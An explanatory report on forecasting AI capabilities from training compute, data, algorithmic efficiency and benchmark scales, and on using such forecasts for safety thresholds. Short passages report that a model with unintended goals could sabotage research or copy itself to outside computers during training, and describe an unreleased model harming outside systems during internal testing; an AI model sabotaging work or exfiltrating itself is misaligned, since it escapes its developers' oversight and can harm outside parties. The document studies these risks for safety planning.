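# Forecasting AI capabilities from training inputs and evaluations: methods, accuracy and use in safety decisions

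## What a capability forecast predicts, and from what

AI capability forecasting means estimating, before a developer has trained or tested a model, what that model will be able to do. Forecasters use what goes into making a model, above all computing power, and how earlier models scored on tests. Much of the interest in these forecasts comes from safety planning. A company that expects its next model to be good at breaking into computers needs defences in place by the time that model exists.

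These models are neural networks, and training adjusts their numerical weights step by step to reduce their mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Post-training refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers then add software, called scaffolding, that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. Developers don't program a model's abilities by hand, so they find out what it can do by testing it.

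An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, and a benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks. The score can depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra computation that a tester uses to draw out the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from computer security in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Researchers on a later project gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Testers can therefore prove that a model has an ability by getting a good score, but they can't tell from a bad score how much more it could do.

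Developers link these results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model crosses the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate finding and exploiting operationally relevant software flaws. It crosses the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

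### Why developers want the answer early

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) against relying on tests run between training and release. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as the weights exist, and employees can misuse a model the public has never seen. A model pursuing goals its developers did not intend could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers during training or internal use. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adds in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before release, which makes those systems a prime target for hostile states. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model did harm outside the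 company during internal testing in 2026, after staff had missed or failed to act on earlier warning signs.

Testing also takes time. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among the large developers, automated comparisons with older models take days, and closer assessments of a model near a threshold take up to a couple of weeks. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), studies that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful can take months, while new models appear week to week.

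Safeguards are even slower and more expensive to put in place. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to that finding and to the earlier incident together: a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, a hold on its largest planned run, and the rebuilding of research environments at "great cost". The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. With a forecast some months ahead, OpenAI would still have had to do this work, but could have done more of it before the model needed it.

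### Error, score and date

People who forecast AI capabilities may predict, in order of increasing difficulty, a model's training error, its score on a test, or the date on which some model crosses a threshold.

Training error, or loss, measures how badly a model predicts its data, such as the next word in a text. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, and fitted formulas called scaling laws can predict a large model's loss before it is trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, accepts this for overall loss but warns that the same kind of extrapolation fails for individual capabilities. Loss by itself is also of little use to a safety team, because nobody can tell from it whether a model can write a working exploit.

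Test scores are closer to what the safety team wants, and averages over many tasks remain fairly predictable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) cites one study that predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model it predicted. Another study it cites was off by up to 20 points when projecting broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power. Scores on single tasks often lack this predictability. Ganguli and colleagues described the contrast in 2022 as one between "predictability" and "surprise", and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the history of that distinction.

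Test scores can jump unexpectedly partly because of how tests award marks. Suppose an answer counts only if ten steps in a row are right, and the model gets each step right independently with probability *p*. Its score is then *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score goes from 11% to 35% to 90%, so a gradual improvement looks like a leap. But training itself is also partly unpredictable. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on the finding that, among models of the same size that differ only in their random starting weights, some can solve a task reliably while others fail entirely, with the share that succeed rising with size. In experiments on Pythia, a family of small open models, the paper traces the sudden gains to the moment when a model learns to attend to the relevant parts of its input. For a task of this kind,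 even a perfect forecast of training error would leave the score uncertain.

To predict when a model will reach a capability threshold, the forecaster must do all of this, predict how fast the inputs will grow, and translate a test score into the real-world ability that the threshold describes. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 2 to 6 times. Multiplied together, these give growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) of 10 to 30 times a year. An ability that needs a thousand times more effective compute would then arrive in three years at the low rate and about two at the high one. This range does not include uncertainty about the thousandfold figure itself. To translate scores into real-world ability, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a regression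 that estimates harmful uplift, the extra help a model gives someone trying to do harm, as a weighted sum of scores on public benchmarks. Human trials would serve as spot checks and as a follow-up whenever the estimate passes a preset level.

Date forecasts have a poor record. The Google DeepMind researchers cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI made before 2015, in which the experts contradicted one another and their predictions resembled those of laypeople. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. These forecasts concern a distant and very general milestone, so they are stronger evidence against predictions of dates decades away than against a developer's estimate for its next model.

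### From inputs to a decision

A forecast that a developer can act on has five parts: a measure of the training inputs, a scale of capability, a curve relating the two, the probability implied by the curve that a model will reach some threshold, and a decision that depends on that probability. Each can fail separately. The forecaster may count computing power but overlook better data or a new training method. The scale may measure something other than the ability of interest, for instance when a model has seen the test questions in training, or when it does well in a controlled test but badly in ordinary use. A curve that fits past models may not fit the next one. The probability may account for the scatter of past scores but not for uncertainty about the curve's shape. Even a sound forecast is of no use if it arrives too late for anyone to build the safeguards, or if nobody has decided how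 to respond to it.

OpenAI's planning for cyber risk in late 2025 is a small example. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that its models' success rate in capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems, rose from 27% in August to 76% in November. In December the company warned that upcoming models were likely to pose a "high" cyber risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and it began preparing safeguards on that assumption. The decision was sensible, but the published figures could not have supported one that needed a more precise forecast, because "likely" is a loose probability and extending the trend in a straight line for another three months gives an impossible success rate of 125%.

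Those figures follow a trend over calendar time, as many public forecasts do, and use no training inputs. The *International AI Safety Report* does the same for the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with 80% success. In the data available in late 2025, that length was 30 minutes of a human expert's time and had been doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, it would reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Outsiders can make such a projection without private knowledge of a developer's plans, and it works as long as computing power, data and algorithms together keep improving at the same pace. A forecast from inputs instead predicts what a training run of a given size and design will produce, whenever it happens. The Google DeepMind researchers base their safety plan on the relationship between inputs and capabilities. They expect general capabilities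 to rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but they expressly do not assume the same for calendar time, because AI systems that do AI research could make the inputs themselves grow faster.

Either kind of forecast can be a point forecast, which gives a single best guess, or a probabilistic one, which attaches chances to the possible outcomes. In a Forecasting Research Institute study cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, experts gave a 50% chance that models would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A point forecast of 60 on a test where scores below 70 count as safe doesn't show how likely the model is to cross that threshold. If the errors in past forecasts of this kind followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance is about 16%, and with a standard deviation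 of 20 points it is about 31%. A developer might accept one of those risks and refuse the other.

### The warning-signs assumption

Most safety plans that rely on evaluations assume that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, which requires less than a full forecast. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces passages in which Google DeepMind relies on "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds, which should flag a model that may reach a dangerous level before the next round of assessment. The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the dangerous level.

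*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators consider how future models could cause harm, identify precursor abilities that should appear first, design tasks to stand in for those precursors, and try to get the current model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer stops until it has adequate precautions. The paper lists several conditions for this to work. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability, or a model could acquire that ability without showing the precursor. The gap in computing power between the two must be wide enough for a scheduled test to fall within it. Evaluators must also elicit the precursor fully and track every input that raises capability. Barnett and Thiergart grant that some orderings are plausible. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write code with a sophisticated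 hidden back door. But they find no method for rigorously establishing such an order or for predicting the size of the gap, and no track record of accurate forecasts to use instead.

Their companion paper describes two ways the plan could fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be narrower than expected, so that the dangerous ability appears between two tests. Or both may appear together because a third factor produces them, such as a sudden improvement in elicitation methods, in which case more frequent testing does not help. If the risk is misuse by outsiders, thorough testing after training could still catch the problem before release. But a model that might act against its developers could do so during training or internal use, and Barnett and Thiergart consider this case much harder. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend the assumptions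 behind the plan, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

The best defence of the assumption comes from the Google DeepMind researchers. They allow that capabilities may jump, but argue that surprises are tolerable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general, because a model that suddenly excels at one narrow skill will usually still lack others that a serious attack requires. They searched the literature on sudden gains and found only a few cases in which a model went from chance level to above 90% on a task in one step. Their two examples, GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to trip models up, both involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power or more. Tests at closer intervals might have detected the rise earlier. The researchers concede that less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins, and that a new elicitation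 technique discovered outside the company could suddenly strengthen models already in public use.

This is good evidence that general ability grows without great leaps, which makes a gap between warning and danger more likely. But a safety plan depends on knowing that a particular precursor comes before a particular danger, and by how much, and smooth averages cannot show this. Barnett and Thiergart show that the order is unproven, not that warnings usually fail. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is hardly more confident than the critics and calls the science of capability prediction "nascent". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wrote in a 2025 call for research that evaluations are closer to "snapshots of current model performance than guides to future development".

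Experiments can test the assumption directly, at least in small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), researchers predicted when an ability would appear in individual training runs, and their method passed three blind tests. The ability depended on induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern in a text, and the researchers already knew what precedes these. Safety teams mostly lack this advantage, because most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. The researchers could also measure false alarms by training models with the ability blocked and checking that the method gave no warning. A leading developer typically has a single run of its largest model and no blocked version to compare it with. The researchers consider a library of such blocked runs the most useful part of their work for developers to adopt.

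## Measuring the training inputs

To predict a model's capabilities from its training inputs, a forecaster needs a figure for each input. Pre-training compute is the easiest to measure. Data quality, better algorithms and reinforcement learning are harder to measure, and published figures for them differ widely.

### Pre-training compute

Researchers count compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it does one multiplication and one addition per parameter (another name for a weight). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. Training therefore needs roughly

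*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, including repeats. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so *C* ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵. The same figure appears in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list kept by a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these *N* includes only the active part.

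If a developer doesn't publish *N* and *D*, researchers can estimate training compute from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Utilisation is usually a guess. *Estimation* puts it at 30–50% for large training runs, while Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes 15–35% for pre-training.

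### Data

Developers measure the quantity of data in tokens. Data quality has no unit of its own, so researchers express it as a compute multiplier, the factor by which better text reduces the compute a model needs to reach a given score. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured this by training small models with different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in data over those years reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the improvement in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

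The multiplier depends on the test. Models trained on a 2020 collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions scored worse than those trained on an older collection of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because the test consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The multiplier may also depend on model size. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large model trained only on strictly filtered text would run out of new text and have to repeat what it had already seen. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four million times as much compute as the largest of these runs, so the factor of 12 is weak evidence about leading models.

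Text written by other models complicates the count further. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Forecasters normally count only the student's compute, so the teacher's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency.

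### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Effective compute combines the amount of computing with how well developers use it:

*E* = *g* × *C*

Here *C* is physical training compute. The efficiency factor *g* is how many times more compute a developer would have needed to reach the same capability with the methods of a chosen reference date. *g* is 1 at the reference date.

If physical compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. If the efficiency estimate is off by a factor of two, the true growth could be as low as 6-fold or as high as 24-fold. If that error persists for three years, it compounds, and the central estimate of a 1,728-fold increase has a low of 216-fold and a high of about 13,800-fold. A thousandfold increase would take 2.8 years at the central rate, 3.9 at the low rate and 2.2 at the high rate. *From AGI to ASI*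 (2026) uses similar numbers in its forecast. It multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth a year.

Nobody can observe *g* directly. The simplest way to estimate it is to pick a level of capability and see how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. With few models at each level, the estimate can be badly wrong. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the compute, which would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, each year.

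Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. They first combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* rises as methods improve. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had built with the same recipe. With *k* fixed, they could calculate *b* for every model and see how fast it rose among the leaders. The average *k* was 0.168 and *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

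They had enough data for only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series. Llama 2 gave a *k* of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20 times. With a smaller *k*, extra compute accounts for less of the observed progress and better methods must account for more. The split makes little difference to a forecast as long as compute and efficiency both keep growing at their past rates, because either split fits the same trend. But if compute stopped growing, capability would rise by 0.26 points a year on the Llama 2 figures and by 0.40 on the Llama 3.1 figures, a large difference.

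*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures the fall in the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments on individual inventions to reconstruct the total gain.

| Source | Basis | Gain per year | Stated range |
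|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of a fixed score | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments and extrapolation, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | not given |
| Patel and Han | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |

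The narrow range in the last row covers only the noise in that experiment. It leaves out any gains that appear only in larger models and everything that happens after pre-training.

Most of these estimates count better data as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data was the larger part, and the experiment by Patel and Han supports this at small scale. Many estimates also wrongly assume that all developers are equally efficient at any one time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Some developers got up to 61 times more out of their compute than others. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those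 at the 10th. Part of that spread must come from post-training and distillation, because the study's compute figures, calculated as 6*ND*, exclude both.

Compute still explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models in that study, mainly because the top model's compute had grown almost 5,000-fold in about two years. An outsider could therefore use compute to predict the leading score reasonably well, but not the score of a particular small model. The data end in March 2025, before the leading developers had put much of their effort into reinforcement learning.

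#### Gains that depend on scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and modern transformers at several sizes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and LSTMs were common before them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for training error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

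When the results were extrapolated to the size of large training runs in 2023, the switch to transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data added a factor of 3.7, and smaller inventions added 2.6. The combined gain was about 3,360, compared with 22,000 in an earlier study that assumed efficiency depended only on the date. Gains from separate inventions also overlapped. In the small experiments, multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A developer who tests ideas one at a time and multiplies the gains will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

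If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who uses effective compute should therefore state which older model is the reference and the scale at which the comparison holds.

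However, the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures are extrapolations of about a hundred-thousandfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the simple product *g* × *C* is wrong but offers another reason for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning larger runs. If so, researchers with a fixed budget might find other kinds of improvement, and progress would depend less on growing compute than the historical record suggests.

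### Reinforcement-learning compute

In 2022, pre-training took nearly all the compute that went into a language model. A forecaster who knew *N* and *D* could therefore describe most of the training with one number, pre-training compute, if the developer had balanced the two sensibly. By 2025, that number was no longer enough to compare even successive models from one company. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI made GPT-5 the better model with less compute by putting more of it into post-training.

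During reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each problem, and a program scores them. Writing the answers takes much of the compute, which 6*ND* does not include. Chips also run less efficiently during this stage, and Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation. Researchers therefore often report GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, although different types of chip do different amounts of computation in an hour. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

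The same paper proposes a formula for how performance grows:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

*R* is the share of problems the model solves after *C* GPU-hours, *R*₀ is the share it solved at the start, and *A* is the ceiling on that share. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, then continued the run to 100,000, and the results stayed close to the prediction.

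This is a good result, but for a narrow task. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the curve holds only for one starting model and one recipe. For example, changing the recipe to use more exact arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the curve's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* points out that the method only predicts the end of a run from its beginning, while pre-training scaling laws can do much more.

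In a harder test, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run: the formula above, and a simpler one in which every doubling of compute brings the same gain. Both curves fitted almost perfectly. When the researchers continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the mathematics model followed the simpler curve while the other levelled off. The close early fit did not indicate whether a run would level off.

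Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less so for coding and planning. Even the direction of change can be hard to predict. After Qwen and Gemma models were trained on the same mathematics problems, one family improved while the other got worse on many other tasks. A developer can therefore use these curves to decide whether to continue a run, but has little basis for predicting abilities that the training does not directly exercise. This is a serious gap for safety because developers rarely train a model on the dangerous task itself.

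### Compute spent when the model is used

A trained model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take a hundred times as many. Reasoning models improve their answers by writing at such length. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute.

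Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the untrained starting model used by Cheng and colleagues solved 3.8% of problems on the first try, but 34% at least once in 1,024 tries. The higher figure matters when a user can easily check the result, as an attacker can with a software exploit. Tools and scaffolding can produce a similar gain without any change to the training inputs, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo on memory flaws.

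A forecast of a test score should therefore state how many tokens, attempts and tools the model will have. A dollar budget is less stable because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* observes. A model that needs $1,000 to complete a dangerous task this year may need far less next year, even without further training.

### What developers know and outsiders must guess

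A developer knows the size of its model and the number of tokens and GPU-hours used in each stage of training, and it can plan the next run in the same units. It can also measure the value of a new method by training small models with and without it, but it can't be sure that the gain will hold at larger scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale.

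Outsiders often lack even the basic figures. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Each chip can do 989 trillion operations a second. With utilisation of 15–35%, multiplying the lowest values gives 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and multiplying the highest gives 4.9 × 10²⁶, more than ten times as many. The likely range is narrower because errors in the estimates may partly offset each other.

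If the hardware is secret too, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, using models whose compute is public for comparison. In tests on known models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4.5, the method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, near the bottom of the range estimated from hardware. These estimates can't be used to fit a curve of scores against compute, because they are derived from the scores. The method also fails for reasoning models, whose results depend on the compute used to run them. The list gives no number for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

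Disclosure has become rarer even at companies that used to publish a lot. Meta released the details behind the Llama 3.1 calculation, but according to *Life After Llama* it withheld the parameter count, architecture and training data of its 2026 model Muse Spark. Meta said Muse Spark matched an older Llama model with less than a tenth of the training compute. Without the underlying figures, outsiders can't tell how much of that reduction came from better algorithms, better data or distillation.

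## Measuring capability on a scale that can be projected forward

To relate capability to training inputs, forecasters need a scale to measure it on. Benchmark scores provide one, but only between 0% and 100%. As Ho and colleagues point out, a test can't distinguish between two models that both score zero or both get everything right, even if one is much better than the other. A test is informative only in the middle of its range, and new models often pass through that middle within months. The test is then saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum, so no single test covers several years of progress.

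Researchers can write harder tests, but each generation costs more than the last. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost around $100,000, a price that shocked many academics in 2024, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Epoch AI and METR have instead built scales without a maximum. Epoch AI's combines many benchmarks, and METR's uses human working time as its unit.

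### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index uses a statistical model from Ho and colleagues. Each AI model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. With a larger *α*, scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of capability.

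The table below uses two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 4. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of GPT-4o and GPT-5, as well as the rate of progress for the leading models, 0.55 units a year, which is added in the last two rows.

| Model | Capability | Easier test (*D* = 2.2) | Harder test (*D* = 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 86% | 20% |
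| One year after GPT-5 | 3.20 | 98% | 69% |
| Two years after GPT-5 | 3.75 | 99.8% | 95% |

In the second year the easier test gains less than two points, although capability rises as much as in the first.

In practice the researchers know only the scores and must infer everything else from them. GPT-5 took both tests, so they can use its scores, 86% on the easier test and 20% on the harder one, to compare the tests' difficulty. The log-odds of those scores (the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate) are 1.8 and −1.4. Dividing the difference of 3.2 by the slope of 4 gives a gap in difficulty of 0.8 units. A later model that took only the harder test and scored 69% must then have a capability of 3.20, and the forecaster can compare it with GPT-4o even if the two never took a useful test in common. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and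 slopes together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. For example, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The capability of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line, at 0.45 to 0.67 units a year (95% interval). This is encouraging for forecasting, because the method uses no release dates or compute figures that could have imposed such a line. But a single number per model hides specialisation. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

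### METR's time horizon

METR starts from how long people take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

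ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *a* reflects the agent's ability, and *b* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* = 0.5, which is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of 30-minute tasks and 40% of four-hour tasks. Its log-odds of success drop from 1.39 to −0.41 over three doublings of task length, so *b* is about 0.6. Falling from 80% to 50% success means a drop of 1.39 in log-odds, which takes 2.3 doublings from 30 minutes. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore about 150 minutes, five times its 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

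The horizon measures difficulty, and the agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. The agent's even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore be reliable at a particular dangerous task much longer than its horizon.

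The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the others. It explained 85% of the variation:

horizon in minutes = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

For GPT-5, the conversion gives a horizon of 181 minutes, while METR's own estimates are 138 minutes on its first set of tasks and 214 on its second. At a growth rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon becomes 7.6 times as long each year, doubling about every four months. The conversion also magnifies errors. Over three years, growth of 0.67 units a year instead of 0.45 makes the predicted horizon 11 times as long.

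### Precision at the frontier

Both scales are least precise for the newest models, which matter most to a forecaster. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them. At the time of their study, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is roughly four months of progress.

METR's estimates have become very uncertain. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimates for models since 2023, the ends of that interval are almost 16 months of progress apart. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty to a nearly saturated set of tasks, with few very long ones. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16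 hours were unreliable.

The interval is so wide because there are few long tasks. Suppose a model solves 60% of 31 tasks that each take a person eight hours. Its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 43% to 77%, which puts the horizon anywhere from 6 to 33 hours if *b* is 0.6. The real analysis also uses shorter tasks, but these can mislead. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops below 50% at a shorter task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that using the same slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's separate slopes did.

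The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. If the recorded times are all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3. Including the people who tried and failed raises horizons by 28–47%.

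The doubling time, though, changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would affect the slope. In that case, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the published trend.

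Longer tasks would narrow the intervals, but they are hard to make. Cotra thought METR might struggle to build tasks that could measure the best agents through the end of 2026.

### When the test changes

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
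| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, which makes the trend steeper, even though each model's new estimate generally lies within its old interval. Over two years, a doubling time of 165 days gives 21-fold growth, one of 131 days gives 48-fold, and the 89-day figure gives about 290-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

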